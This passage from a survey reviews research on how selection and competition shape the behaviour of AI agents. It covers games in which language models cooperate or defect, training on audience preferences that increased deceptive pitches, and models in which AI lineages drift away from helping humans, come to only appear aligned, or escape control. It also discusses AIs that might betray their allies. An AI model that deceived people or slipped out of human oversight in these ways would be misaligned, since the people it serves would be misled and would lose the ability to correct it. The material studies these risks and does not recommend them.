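In *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026), agents learned by trial and error and could tend a useful plant or forage for a wild one. Agriculture emerged only in groups of about five agents or fewer. Here too, cooperation failed in larger groups, where cheaters used the crop without helping to grow it.

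A larger population can have the opposite effect if the groups within it stay small. If a free rider loses one unit by ruining a project and its neighbours lose two, it ends up ahead of them but behind agents in groups that succeeded. Comparing agents only within their own group therefore rewards behaviour that a wider comparison would penalise.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studied selection among language models in a collective-risk game. When the population was a single group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least. In one setting, groups selected this way reached their target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. Once the population reached seven or eight agents, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead. Removing a candidate model could change which one selection favoured.

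### Programs that read each other's code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, studied games in which each player submits a program that can read its opponent's code. They gave the language model Kimi-K2 one of three aims: to maximise its payoff, to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting its opponent, or to maximise it using deception where that helped. Pairs of agents played ten rounds. After each round, each agent saw its opponent's previous code and could rewrite its own program.

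One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 3 points each, and two defectors earn 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains one point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses two when its opponent takes a coin of that colour.

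The researchers then used the average payoffs to calculate how the three types would fare under the replicator equation, which also describes selection in the snowdrift game. If xᵢ is the share of type i and A is the table of payoffs for each pairing, its general form is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax].

The first term in the brackets is type i's average payoff against the current mix, and the second is the average for the whole population.

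In the Coin Game, every starting mixture led to a population of pure payoff maximisers, so the cooperative and deceptive types vanished. The prisoner's dilemma had two stable outcomes, one cooperative and one deceptive. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner think cooperation may have done better there because tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, is effective and easy to write.

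Under positive frequency dependence, the starting mixture can determine which type takes over. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat programs earn 30 points each, and two programs that always defect earn 10 each. When the two types meet, tit for tat earns 9 and the defector 14. If x is tit for tat's share of the population, tit for tat earns 21x + 9 on average and defectors earn 4x + 10. Tit for tat therefore takes over if its share starts above 1/17, or about 6%, and dies out if it starts below that.

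The calculation also leaves out new variants, because it uses fixed payoffs for three types. In a population of tit-for-tat programs, a program that always cooperates earns just as much as the others while everyone cooperates, so it could spread by chance. If it became common, defectors could exploit it, and cooperation would be at risk because fewer programs would retaliate.

Retaliation works better in pairs than in large groups, where it also punishes players who cooperated. That may help explain why an earlier study by Willis and other colleagues reached a more hopeful result. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in the earlier study, cooperative strategies by ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually dominated in balanced populations playing the two-player prisoner's dilemma.

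### Separating selection from the models' habits

Language models bring habits from their training into these experiments, and those habits can look like the effects of selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents could repeatedly donate to one another. In each of ten generations, the top half survived and advised newly created agents, which then wrote their own strategies. Cooperation increased with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased with GPT-4o and did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5.

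The new agents might have drifted in these directions even if the survivors had been chosen at random, and Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that their design could not rule this out. The market study therefore includes a control without selection. The agents also don't see the market's rules, so they can't plan for them.

Cooperation by today's language models is likewise weak evidence about what selection would favour. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compared five language models with a mathematical model of selection among simple rules. As the stakes rose, unconditional defectors did better in the mathematical model, while the language models, which had not been selected for their scores in the game, taken together became more cooperative.

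### Training models to win over an audience

Developers can apply selection within a lineage by training a single model on whichever of its outputs succeed, instead of choosing between finished models. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether this makes models less honest. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

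For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. In one method, El and Zou trained the model on the version that the majority preferred. In the other, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version. They then compared the trained model with the original on new items and used GPT-4o to check for deception and other harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points.

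| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Deceptive outputs before training | Deceptive outputs after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harmful content, which also included populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by more than a quarter. The largest relative increase, 189%, was in Qwen's disinformation on social media. In one sales example, the original pitch for a watch case did not mention its material, but the trained model's pitch said it was silicone, a detail that was not in the product description.

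Llama's sales pitches also improved in tests with real people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. But deception can explain little of that improvement. In the simulated tests, only about 0.3% more of Llama's pitches were misleading, so even if every additional one had won, they would explain only a small part of the 5.9-point gain. Unless GPT-4o missed many misleading pitches, most of the gain came from something else, such as livelier writing, and the deception may have been largely a side effect.

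The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much a model loses by being honest. A developer might be able to keep most of the gain by discarding misleading pitches before training. At least 97% of sales pitches were still free of detected misrepresentation after training, though El and Zou trained the models only once and more rounds might have changed that.

In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents repeatedly competed for bids and revised their strategies. Without guidance towards honesty or deception, they moved towards highly deceptive strategies. Agents guided towards honesty could still win often, but deceptive strategies transferred better to new situations.

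### When a choice pays because few others make it

AI agents can also gain from being in the minority. In the El Farol bar problem, people decide separately whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) gives language-model agents a version in which going earns 10 points if fewer than 70% attend but loses 2 if more do, while staying at home always earns 1. Going is better by 9 points below the threshold and worse by 3 above it.

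*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) describes a similar contest among seven agents running small language models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. In each of 500 rounds, each agent either tried to use a shared resource or held back. If demand stayed within capacity, the agents that tried gained a point and the others lost one. If demand exceeded capacity, the payoffs were reversed. With a capacity of three, the minority choice always won, so if a fourth agent joined three that were using the resource, all four would lose.

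Each language model forecast the next round's demand. Each agent had a number between 0 and 1 that determined how far it followed its model's forecast or did the opposite, and this number changed with experience. In the most elaborate version, agents could also form groups with others of similar disposition. They typically split into three agents that followed their forecasts, three that opposed them and one on its own. Group membership depended more on disposition than on model family, since one OPT model consistently joined the Pythia models.

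Even with a rarity advantage, the agents were not good at sharing. With a capacity of one, demand exceeded capacity in 91.5% of rounds. Agents that followed their forecasts, however, won 84% of the time, mostly by holding back. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) likewise found that language-model agents coordinated no better than humans or simple baselines.

All seven of Johnson's agents had the same goal, to be on the winning side. They remained split over how to use a forecast, but an agent could switch from one way to the other without changing its goal. The agents also did not reproduce or die, and the program that ran the contest included the rules for forming groups. The study is therefore good evidence that a tactic can succeed because it is rare, but it doesn't test whether rarity can preserve a value that puts its holder at a disadvantage.

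### Rewarding agents for being different

In Johnson's contest, rarity was an advantage because capacity was limited. *The Clone Game* (2026) proposes adding such an advantage deliberately. When many agents share prompts and training, they may behave so similarly that an attack that works on one works on the rest, even if each agent performs well. The paper's learning method, Eco-MD, rewards an agent for choosing actions that are rare in the population and gives it a private niche.

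Across six games, the method reduced the average success rate of attacks from 61% under Hedge, a standard learning method, to 47%. A measure of how often agents made the same choice fell from 0.57 to 0.43. The agents kept 94% of the welfare they achieved under Hedge. The designers added the bonus only because they wanted variety, so the protection is deliberate. *Digital Evolution for Ecology Research* describes an older technique of the same kind, fitness sharing, which lowers a program's score as the number of similar programs rises.

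Such a bonus could protect honesty, depending on which differences it rewards. Suppose honest sales agents earn 10% less than dishonest ones, and each type receives a bonus of 15% multiplied by the other type's share of the population. Honest agents would then settle at one sixth of the population. But if the bonus rewarded unusual wording, dishonest agents could earn it by telling the same lie in different ways, and the honest ones would still die out.

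## Mathematical models of costly helpfulness under selection

A simulation shows which type wins a particular game, but a formula also shows how the result depends on each condition. Two papers from November 2026 provide formulas for costly values. In one, AI systems that are helpful to humans multiply more slowly in ordinary times but recover better from disasters. In the other, using AI agents that cannot cheat makes the people who want such agents rarer.

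### Helping humans as insurance

Lo and Zhao treat an AI lineage as a population of instances, each a fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy of a model. In every cycle of training and deployment, an instance either spends all its earnings on making more instances or gives up a fraction c of its earnings to provide a service to humans, such as public health work. They call the first action self-directed and the second aligned. The lineage's inherited trait is f, the share of its instances that take the aligned action.

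The benefit to humans does not by itself offset this disadvantage. If healthier and richer people buy more computing power from every lineage, the lineages that never helped gain as much as those that did. Alignment can spread only if aligned instances receive something that others do not, which in this model happens after a disaster.

Instances of one lineage share weights, hardware and infrastructure, so a single failure can disable them all. Such failures happen in a fraction p of cycles. Humans then restore some instances, preferring those that helped them. Helping humans therefore slightly reduces a lineage's fitness in normal cycles but makes it more likely to be restored after a failure that might otherwise end it.

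Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, explain why such insurance can be advantageous. Their imaginary animals nest either in a valley or on a plateau. It is sunny three quarters of the time, and then valley nesters triple while plateau nesters leave no young. When it rains, the reverse happens. In their simulation, a type that always chose the valley grew from 10 animals to nearly 16 million in 13 generations, while a type that chose it 75% of the time reached only about 31,000. Rain in the next generation wiped out the first type. By generation 25, the second type numbered 174 million.

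Selection favors mixing only because the same weather hits every nest. If each animal had its own niche with its own weather, some valley nests would always succeed, and the type that always chose the valley would outcompete the others.

Because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, the type that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth. Suppose humans restore only aligned instances, and the lineage cannot recover without them. Its growth rate is then

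G(f) = p ln(Hf) + (1 − p) ln[m(1 − cf)],

where H is the number of copies that a restored instance leaves after a failure and m is the number that a self-directed instance leaves in a normal cycle. The growth rate is highest where its slope is zero, which means that

p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − cf), and so f = p/c.

In one of Lo and Zhao's cases, failures happen in 5% of cycles and helping costs an instance 10% of its earnings, so selection favours an aligned share of one half. The table uses their other values for this case, m = 2 and H = 1.

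| Aligned share | Copies per instance, normal cycle | Copies per instance, after a failure | Simple average | Long-run growth per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0 | 1.90 | extinct at the first failure |
| 25% | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.87 | ×1.760 |
| 50% | 1.90 | 0.50 | 1.83 | ×1.777 |
| 75% | 1.85 | 0.75 | 1.80 | ×1.768 |
| 100% | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.76 | ×1.748 |

The self-directed lineage has the highest simple average but cannot survive a failure. The half-aligned lineage grows fastest over many cycles.

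This shelter partly protects helpfulness against less helpful imitators. A variant with an aligned share of 40% instead of 50% gains about 1% on the original in each normal cycle, or 22% over the 19 normal cycles that typically accompany one failure. The failure then leaves it with 20% fewer copies per instance, which puts it about 2% behind overall. But a fully aligned lineage would also lose to the half-aligned one, so the shelter preserves only half of the original helpfulness.

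The result assumes that instances choose their actions independently, but copies of one model may well behave alike. Lo and Zhao also analyse a lineage whose instances, in any cycle, either all help humans or all help themselves. Mixing then no longer spreads the risk, and selection favours either full alignment or none. Alignment survives under fewer conditions, but selection does not weaken it where it does survive.

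### How accurate human rewards must be

Humans will sometimes restore the wrong instances, and AI systems may be able to recover without them. Let s be the probability that humans restore an aligned instance after a failure, and 1 − s the probability that they restore a self-directed one. Let a be the lineage's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of the human capacity. The share that selection favours is then

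f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1),

or zero if this comes out negative, and 1 if it exceeds 1. The first term is the value of alignment as insurance. The second accounts for the protection that self-directed instances get without paying for it, either because humans restore them by mistake or because the lineage restores itself. In the example, an accuracy of 90% reduces the aligned share from 50% to 38%, and an accuracy of 80% reduces it to 18%.

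Alignment disappears when f reaches zero, which gives two thresholds. It survives only if humans are accurate enough,

s > [p + (1 − p)c(1 + a)]/[2p + (1 − p)c],

or, equivalently, if the lineage depends on them enough:

a < (2s − 1)p/[(1 − p)c] − (1 − s).

| Case, with c = 10% | Accuracy needed if AI cannot restore itself | Limit on self-restoration if humans are perfectly accurate |
|---|---|---|
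| Failures in 5% of cycles | 74% | 0.53 |
| Failures in 2% of cycles | 86% | 0.20 |
| Failures in 5% of cycles, all instances acting together | 88% | 0.16 |

In the second case, a lineage stops helping once it can do a fifth as much to restore itself as humans can. It would still benefit greatly from human help, but the extra help it could earn by being aligned would no longer make up for what it loses by helping.

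Peas and other legumes also reward helpful partners, but with limited accuracy. Soil bacteria called rhizobia live in nodules on the plants' roots and turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plants can use, receiving carbon in return. This work takes resources, so a strain that does less of it might reproduce faster. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* notes that the bacteria can divide within hours while the plants take months or years to reproduce, which makes cheaters much more likely to arise among the bacteria. Lo and Zhao assume a similar imbalance, with 25 to 120 AI generations for each human one.

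Plants may be unable to reject a bad partner in advance, but they can punish it later. In *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, Westhoek, Field and colleagues (2017) compared strains that differed only in whether they could fix nitrogen, and found that the plant did not select against the non-fixing strain at entry. In *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026) used a strain that fixed nitrogen at about 30% of the normal rate. When the plant also had a better strain, the 30% strain's nodules contained fewer nitrogen-fixing cells than when the alternative fixed no nitrogen.

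However, the peas adjusted their support for each nodule as a whole. When a good and a useless strain shared a nodule, the plant gave both as little support as it gave a nodule with only the useless strain. Customers who judge a company's fleet of AI agents by its overall results would likewise punish the honest agents along with the dishonest ones.

The punishment's effect on bacterial reproduction is less certain. The nitrogen-fixing cells cannot reproduce, and after 28 days the plants had shrunk the reproductive cells but not reduced their number. In an earlier experiment, the number of reproductive cells had fallen sharply by day 56.

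Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?*, argue that a host must detect even small differences if partners can gain by contributing slightly less. In Lo and Zhao's model, humans only have to tell two actions apart. It would be harder to tell a fully honest agent from one that occasionally distorts the truth slightly.

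### How the insurance can lapse

Growth in the AI population alone can end the insurance. Suppose humans are perfectly accurate but can provide only a fixed total amount of restoration, shared among all AI instances. In the example, a lineage with a self-restoration capacity a of 0.1 has an aligned share of about 40%. If the AI population grows fivefold, each instance can expect a fifth as much human help, so a rises to 0.5 and the aligned share falls to 2.5%. At six times the original population, the aligned share is zero.

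The loss of alignment is permanent if AI can keep growing without human help. If it can't, failures shrink the AI population, each remaining instance can again expect more help, and alignment returns.

A lineage can also protect itself, for instance by spending resources on backups. With 95% accuracy, a cost of 10% and H = 1, each unit of resources spent on helping humans earns 9 extra units of restoration after a failure. If a unit spent on backups provides 8, the best lineage buys no backups and keeps an aligned share of 45%, which takes about 4.5% of its earnings. If it provides 10, the best lineage stops helping humans altogether and spends about 4.5% of its earnings on backups instead.

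Humans might also stop rewarding alignment. Checking what AI systems have done takes effort, while everyone may benefit from the alignment that results. Lo and Zhao compare people who target their help with people who help at random. If both benefit equally, those who target their help gradually disappear because they spend extra effort. As they do, human help becomes less accurate and alignment disappears too.

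If targeting brings a private benefit, it can persist once enough people do it. In the example with 5% failures, selection does not favour alignment in AI lineages unless at least 49% of people target their help, even if those people never make a mistake. A lone person who targeted their help would be worse off and would not change AI behaviour. Because of this positive frequency dependence, targeting cannot recover once it is rare. In the model, people inherit their habits, and those who target decline because they have fewer descendants. Real institutions could adopt or abandon targeting much faster.

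### Early alignment can be misleading

Humans can also select for alignment by restricting systems they judge to be self-directed, but strong restrictions can instead select for systems that only appear aligned or that escape control. Lo and Zhao simulated what happens after such restrictions end. They started with 101 types, whose aligned shares ranged from 0 to 100%, and penalised self-direction and rewarded alignment for 40 cycles. They then removed the penalties and rewards, leaving only restoration after failures.

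Over the next 50 cycles (one human generation in the model), the average aligned share was at least 0.87 in all three cases tested, but its long-run values were 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38. The median time to come within 0.05 of these values ranged from 600 to 2,200 cycles, or 12 to 45 human generations.

The decline is slow because lineages with similar aligned shares grow at similar rates. In the table above, the 75% lineage grows only about 0.5% more slowly per cycle than the 50% lineage. As with the closely matched annual plants, a short study could miss the decline.

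Without targeted help, the loss is much faster. If helping lowers fitness by 5% and humans restore instances at random, the ratio of a fully aligned lineage to a self-directed one falls to about 8% of its starting value in 50 cycles.

### When surviving alignment is too little for humans

In Lo and Zhao's model, aligned activity increases human population growth and self-directed activity reduces it. As AI becomes more abundant, both effects grow. If nothing limits them, humans need an aligned share above

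v/(u + v),

where u is the benefit of aligned activity and v is the harm from self-directed activity. If the benefit is twice the harm, the required share is one third. In the simulated case that settled at 0.20, alignment would persist indefinitely, but four instances would do harm for every one that helped. Humans would eventually die out if AI could outgrow them without their help.

AI that cannot restore itself at all is less dangerous in this model. As humans decline, they can restore fewer systems, so each failure reduces the AI population further. The AI's harmful influence then shrinks, and the human population cannot fall to zero.

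With some self-restoration, chance can decide the outcome. In one set of simulations, a larger human population could provide more restoration, which favoured alignment and further human growth. But the AI population was also growing, so the aligned share had to become large enough before harm from AI reversed human growth. It became large enough within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs. One successful run had five AI failures in the first human generation, while one unsuccessful run had only one, and its AI population grew too quickly.

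Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from ranges they considered illustrative. Selection favoured some alignment in 7.9% of them, but enough for human survival in only 2.4%. When humans also gave a 20% bonus in normal cycles to instances they judged aligned, the share with enough alignment for human survival rose to 36.4%. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges, so they are not forecasts. The frequency of failures is particularly uncertain, because nobody has a record of events that would have wiped out an AI lineage if humans had not restored it.

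### An AI agent that cannot defect

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) studies competition among the people who use AI systems, rather than among the systems themselves as in Lo and Zhao. Pairs of strangers play a prisoner's dilemma through AI agents, with the same payoffs as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's version: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator when only one defects.

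Selfish people care only about these payoffs. Conditional cooperators also get satisfaction worth 3 from mutual cooperation, so they value it at 6. Nobody can tell which kind a stranger is.

If a conditional cooperator expects the other player to cooperate with probability q, cooperating is worth 6q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 4q + 1, so cooperating is better only if q exceeds one half. Without special AI agents, everyone therefore defects when conditional cooperators make up less than half the population.

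Now suppose people can choose between an unconstrained AI and a "moral" one that can only cooperate, and that each player sees which AI the other has chosen. A conditional cooperator who meets a moral AI can safely cooperate. Let x be the share of conditional cooperators, and suppose nobody yet uses the moral AI. The first conditional cooperator to adopt it gets 6 instead of 1 when meeting another conditional cooperator, and 0 instead of 1 when meeting a selfish person. Adopting it pays if

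5x > 1 − x, or x > 1/6.

The general threshold is (P − S)/(R + b − S), where R is the payoff from mutual cooperation, P is the payoff from mutual defection, S is the payoff from cooperating with a defector, and b is the extra satisfaction. When conditional cooperators make up between one-sixth and one-half of the population, the moral AI thus produces cooperation that would not otherwise occur.

But selfish people can see the moral AI too, and they defect against it. The table applies Ao and Wu's formulas to this example. The payoffs exclude the extra satisfaction, because only material success determines which kind of person becomes more common.

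| Share of conditional cooperators | Proportion of them using the moral AI | Their average payoff | Selfish people's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 1/6 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 40%, both groups earn more than the payoff of 1 they would get without the moral AI, but selfish people gain far more. Conditional cooperators therefore become rarer until they make up a sixth of the population, at which point nobody uses the moral AI.

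Without the moral AI, the share of people with the cooperative preference would have stayed at 40%. Everyone would have defected and earned the same, so the preference would not have reduced anyone's earnings. The moral AI made the preference costly by letting people act on it. One person in six still has the preference at the end, but it no longer affects anyone's behaviour.

Making the moral AI less visible reduces the damage. If each player sees the other's choice only 80% of the time, adopting the moral AI is less attractive, and the decline stops at about 21% instead of 17%. Making the AI slightly unreliable increases the damage. If its constraint fails 10% of the time, others still trust it enough to cooperate, but its users can occasionally defect, so they keep using it for longer and the decline continues to about 16%.

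### Refusing to deal with unconstrained agents

Users of the moral AI lose out because they must deal with everyone they meet. Ao and Wu therefore let each player refuse after seeing the other's AI. Suppose a refusal gives both players 0.5. In one equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy alone, everyone uses the moral AI, refuses to deal with users of unconstrained AIs, and earns 3. A selfish person who switched to an unconstrained AI would meet only refusals and earn 0.5. Selfish people therefore cooperate too, and conditional cooperators stop becoming rarer.

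Other equilibria still favour selfish people. Suppose conditional cooperators make up 40% of the population and most of them use the moral AI. One in six users of an unconstrained AI is then a conditional cooperator who would cooperate with a moral AI. For the moral AI's users, dealing with someone who uses an unconstrained AI is therefore worth 6 × 1/6 = 1 on average, while refusing is worth only 0.5. They accept, and selfish people continue to exploit them.

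Even consistent refusal can fail when conditional cooperators are rare. Suppose they make up only 10% of people, and all of them use the moral AI and refuse to deal with anyone else, while selfish people use unconstrained AIs and deal with one another. Conditional cooperators earn 3 in a tenth of their meetings and 0.5 in the rest, an average of 0.75. Selfish people earn 0.5 in a tenth of their meetings and 1 in the rest, an average of 0.95. Nobody exploits the cooperators, but most of their meetings end in refusal. Their share can therefore keep falling even below one sixth, the level where it would have stopped if refusal had been impossible.

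The model does not determine which equilibrium a population reaches. Players also can't look for another partner after a refusal; if they could, they would lose less by refusing. *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 1994 report on simulations, found that letting players choose and refuse partners could significantly change the results, but did not establish how much this depended on the details of the program. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), preferences affect who pairs with whom, and neither selfish preferences nor preferences for the most efficient outcome always prevail.

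### Selective interaction compared with niches and rarity

Both models depend on selective interaction, in which cooperators receive more cooperation than cheaters do. Suppose a cooperator pays c to give a partner b. If cooperators receive this benefit with probability y and cheaters with probability z, cooperators do better when

(y − z)b > c.

When partners are random, cooperators and cheaters receive help equally often, so selection favors cheaters. If the benefit of receiving help is 1 and the cost of giving it is 0.4, cooperators need to receive help at least 40 percentage points more often than cheaters to keep up.

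Lo and Zhao derive a condition of the same form for rewards in normal cycles. If humans give a bonus worth a fraction B of an instance's normal output, and aligned instances receive it with probability s and others with probability 1 − s, full alignment wins when (2s − 1)B is at least the cost c. At s = 0.9, a bonus of 12.5% would cover a cost of 10%, so helping humans would no longer be a costly trait.

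In Ao and Wu's successful equilibrium, cooperators and selfish people receive equal amounts of cooperation, but selfish people have to cooperate to find partners, so they give up as much as cooperators do. The cooperative preference therefore has no advantage and could disappear by chance in a small population.

Human restoration in Lo and Zhao's model also resembles a separate resource, because aligned instances get more of it. Helping humans gives access to restoration much as producing cellulose gives bacteria access to oxygen at the surface of a tube. The model also resembles the storage effect, since an advantage in rare bad periods makes up for losses in good ones. But in the basic model, a lineage's growth does not depend on how common it is, so rarity gives no advantage and the lineage with the best share of aligned actions eventually replaces all the others. Aligned and self-directed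 actions both persist within that lineage.

Ao and Wu's model has no separate resource, but it has a rarity advantage. Conditional cooperators gain most from the moral AI when few others use it. As it spreads, they can get more of the same cooperation while using an unconstrained AI, so some stop using the moral one. This keeps both kinds of AI in use as long as conditional cooperators are common enough. The rarity advantage does not protect the conditional cooperators themselves, who never earn more than selfish people, but it can preserve the moral AI for a while even as they become rarer.

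### Whether targeted human reward is shelter

Pea plants show that targeted reward can shelter a costly trait. A pea plant supports productive nodules because it needs nitrogen, and as a side effect this preserves the bacteria that fix more of it. A hospital has the same effect on AI systems when it restores the one that served it best and leaves a less helpful one switched off.

This kind of reward is most dependable when the person who checks an AI system also gets the benefit. If everyone benefits equally, nobody has a selfish reason to pay for the checking, and people may need a common rule. A rule that let only tested systems restart would be part of the environment, like a law against fraud, if its purpose was to keep users safe. Lo and Zhao go further and call for institutions that direct resources to aligned systems so that alignment lasts. Such institutions would protect alignment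 deliberately, and alignment would then depend on people's willingness to keep funding them.

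## Whether general and self-copying AI agents would leave any niches

In the cases so far, people did most of the selecting, as customers, developers or the operators who restored failed systems. AI agents might eventually copy, redesign and finance themselves, and then compete mainly with one another. Some researchers expect this to produce many kinds of agents, including some with values that people would recognise. Others fear that it would favour agents that care only about growing. Both views rely heavily on conjecture, but games and simulations provide some evidence about their assumptions.

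### Competition with nothing to spare

The economist Robin Hanson gave an early version of the pessimistic argument in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He reasoned that the colonists who spread best would fill the edge of an expanding civilisation, so selection would determine how colonists behaved there, whatever they had originally wanted. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that agents without leisure, or even without consciousness, might outcompete those that spent time enjoying life. His remedy was a "singleton", a single decision-making power strong enough to control such competition.

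The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) is more hopeful in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, a talk from a December 2025 workshop. The talk responds to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*. In Alexander's scenario, AIs copy themselves until resources run short, and any AI that spends resources on something other than growth loses out.

Millidge points out that plankton already live under such pressure, yet no "uber-plankton" has replaced all the others. Millidge gives four reasons in the talk. Returns diminish, so a mind with twice the computing power may be less than twice as useful. Energy is finite, so an organism that puts more into one ability has less for another. Each species creates opportunities for others, as the citrate-eating bacteria did when they released compounds that their neighbours could eat. When one type becomes common, others evolve to counter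 it, which reduces its advantage.

The well-established diversity of plankton shows that many types survive, but those types may carry few costly traits. *Prochlorococcus*, for example, apparently lost its protective enzyme because losing it saved a tiny fraction of the cell's iron. Selection could therefore remove almost every costly trait that plankton can live without and still leave an ocean full of species.

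### Values that competition might create

Millidge also argues that competition produces values. Groups whose members cooperate can defeat individuals who fight alone, so evolution favoured affection and friendship. Anger helps to punish cheats, and curiosity leads animals to explore. Human societies later turned these drives into ideas such as justice and duty, which help larger groups cooperate. Many other animals have similar drives, so Millidge thinks AI societies might develop them too.

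This requires agents to have roughly equal power, gain from trade, meet repeatedly and remember who cheated. The number of competitors may also matter. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes an argument by Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI that competition between states can have stable outcomes that preserve citizens' welfare, for instance when there are only two states.

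Moral rules also last only if agents find it too expensive to work out the best action every time. Suppose one deal in a hundred offers a safe chance to steal $50. An agent that never steals gives up an average of 50 cents per deal. A rival that checks every deal gains those 50 cents but pays for the computing. If each check costs 60 cents, the honest agent comes out 10 cents ahead, but if it costs 6 cents, the rival comes out 44 cents ahead. Millidge accepts that sufficiently capable AIs might replace moral rules with calculations of this kind.

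Several people who commented on the talk doubted that AI would repeat human history. One pointed out that an AI that gets more chips can use them to run copies of itself. A growing human firm has to recruit strangers, which gives it a reason to be a good partner, but a growing AI may not need partners. Millidge also expects that AIs could merge, and Millidge's commenters discuss what would happen to their values. If an agent that wants staples has 1% of the bargaining power in a merger, the merged agent might give staples 1% of the weight. A value could survive this way without a niche, at least until a competitor appeared that gave it no weight.

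The same critic of copying distinguished caring about a friend from finding friendship useful. People drop useful habits as soon as they find something better, such as a new appointment calendar. An AI that cooperated only because it was useful would betray its allies once betrayal became more useful. Another commenter added that machines might trust one another without including humans, or without being conscious. Corporations have reputations and make agreements, but a world of only corporations would be "a dead one".

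A reply defending the talk conceded much of this. It claimed only that competition can sometimes produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, and accepted that future cooperation might not involve humans.

Human evolution is evidence that selection can produce kindness, but whether it would do so again among AIs is conjecture. Even if it did, cooperation that leaves the cooperator better off is not a costly trait and needs no shelter. The values most at risk are those that benefit others who can offer nothing in return, such as concern for animals or for people who no longer have economic power.

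### Strategy stealing and locusts

In the July 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, Carlsmith expects AI to outcompete human workers at almost everything but notes that this need not make human values uncompetitive. Highly capable AIs might work for human ends, just as a guard hired to protect children can be stronger than the parents who hired them.

The strategy-stealing assumption, which Carlsmith takes from an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is roughly that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage because they can copy whatever strategy works for others. For example, an AI that wants to make people happy and one that wants to make paperclips can gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they use them at the end. An agent that spends 5% of its income on its values every year grows more slowly than a rival that reinvests everything. If it postpones all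 that spending, its values don't slow its growth in the meantime.

Postponement does not help if the competition never ends, or if the value concerns what happens along the way. An agent that refuses to lie cannot put off being honest, and one that protects living people has to feed them now. Carlsmith lists other disadvantages. The most effective strategy might involve suffering that a good agent would refuse to cause. Some values may be harder to spread by persuasion, and careful agents may fall behind reckless ones.

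Carlsmith's hardest case is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants growth and consumption for their own sake. It might burn everything in a galaxy to travel 1% faster to the next one. Even an agent that wanted to make paperclips would not do that, because it would want some of the galaxy left to turn into paperclips.

Two paperclip makers in a wasteful race would both prefer to slow down, so they could agree to do so if each trusted the other to keep its word. Locusts would have no reason to agree because they like the race. Carlsmith therefore thinks the best futures would probably require limits on such competitors, perhaps including a ban on creating them. These limits would be deliberate protection, and Carlsmith warns that the power needed to enforce them could lead to tyranny or stagnation.

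Carlsmith concedes that choosing locusts as the rival is "a little cheat-sy", because the argument needs only one dangerous type out of all possible agents, and real competition might never produce it. Even so, an agent that begins to value power for its own sake may gain a small advantage, so selection could favour partial locusts long before complete ones existed.

A world of locusts might also be less bleak than the name suggests. They would need intelligence to build spaceships, and if consciousness comes with intelligence, they might be conscious. They could also be diverse, because which agent is most competitive depends on the environment. In Carlsmith's example, a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

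### Can one general agent fill every niche?

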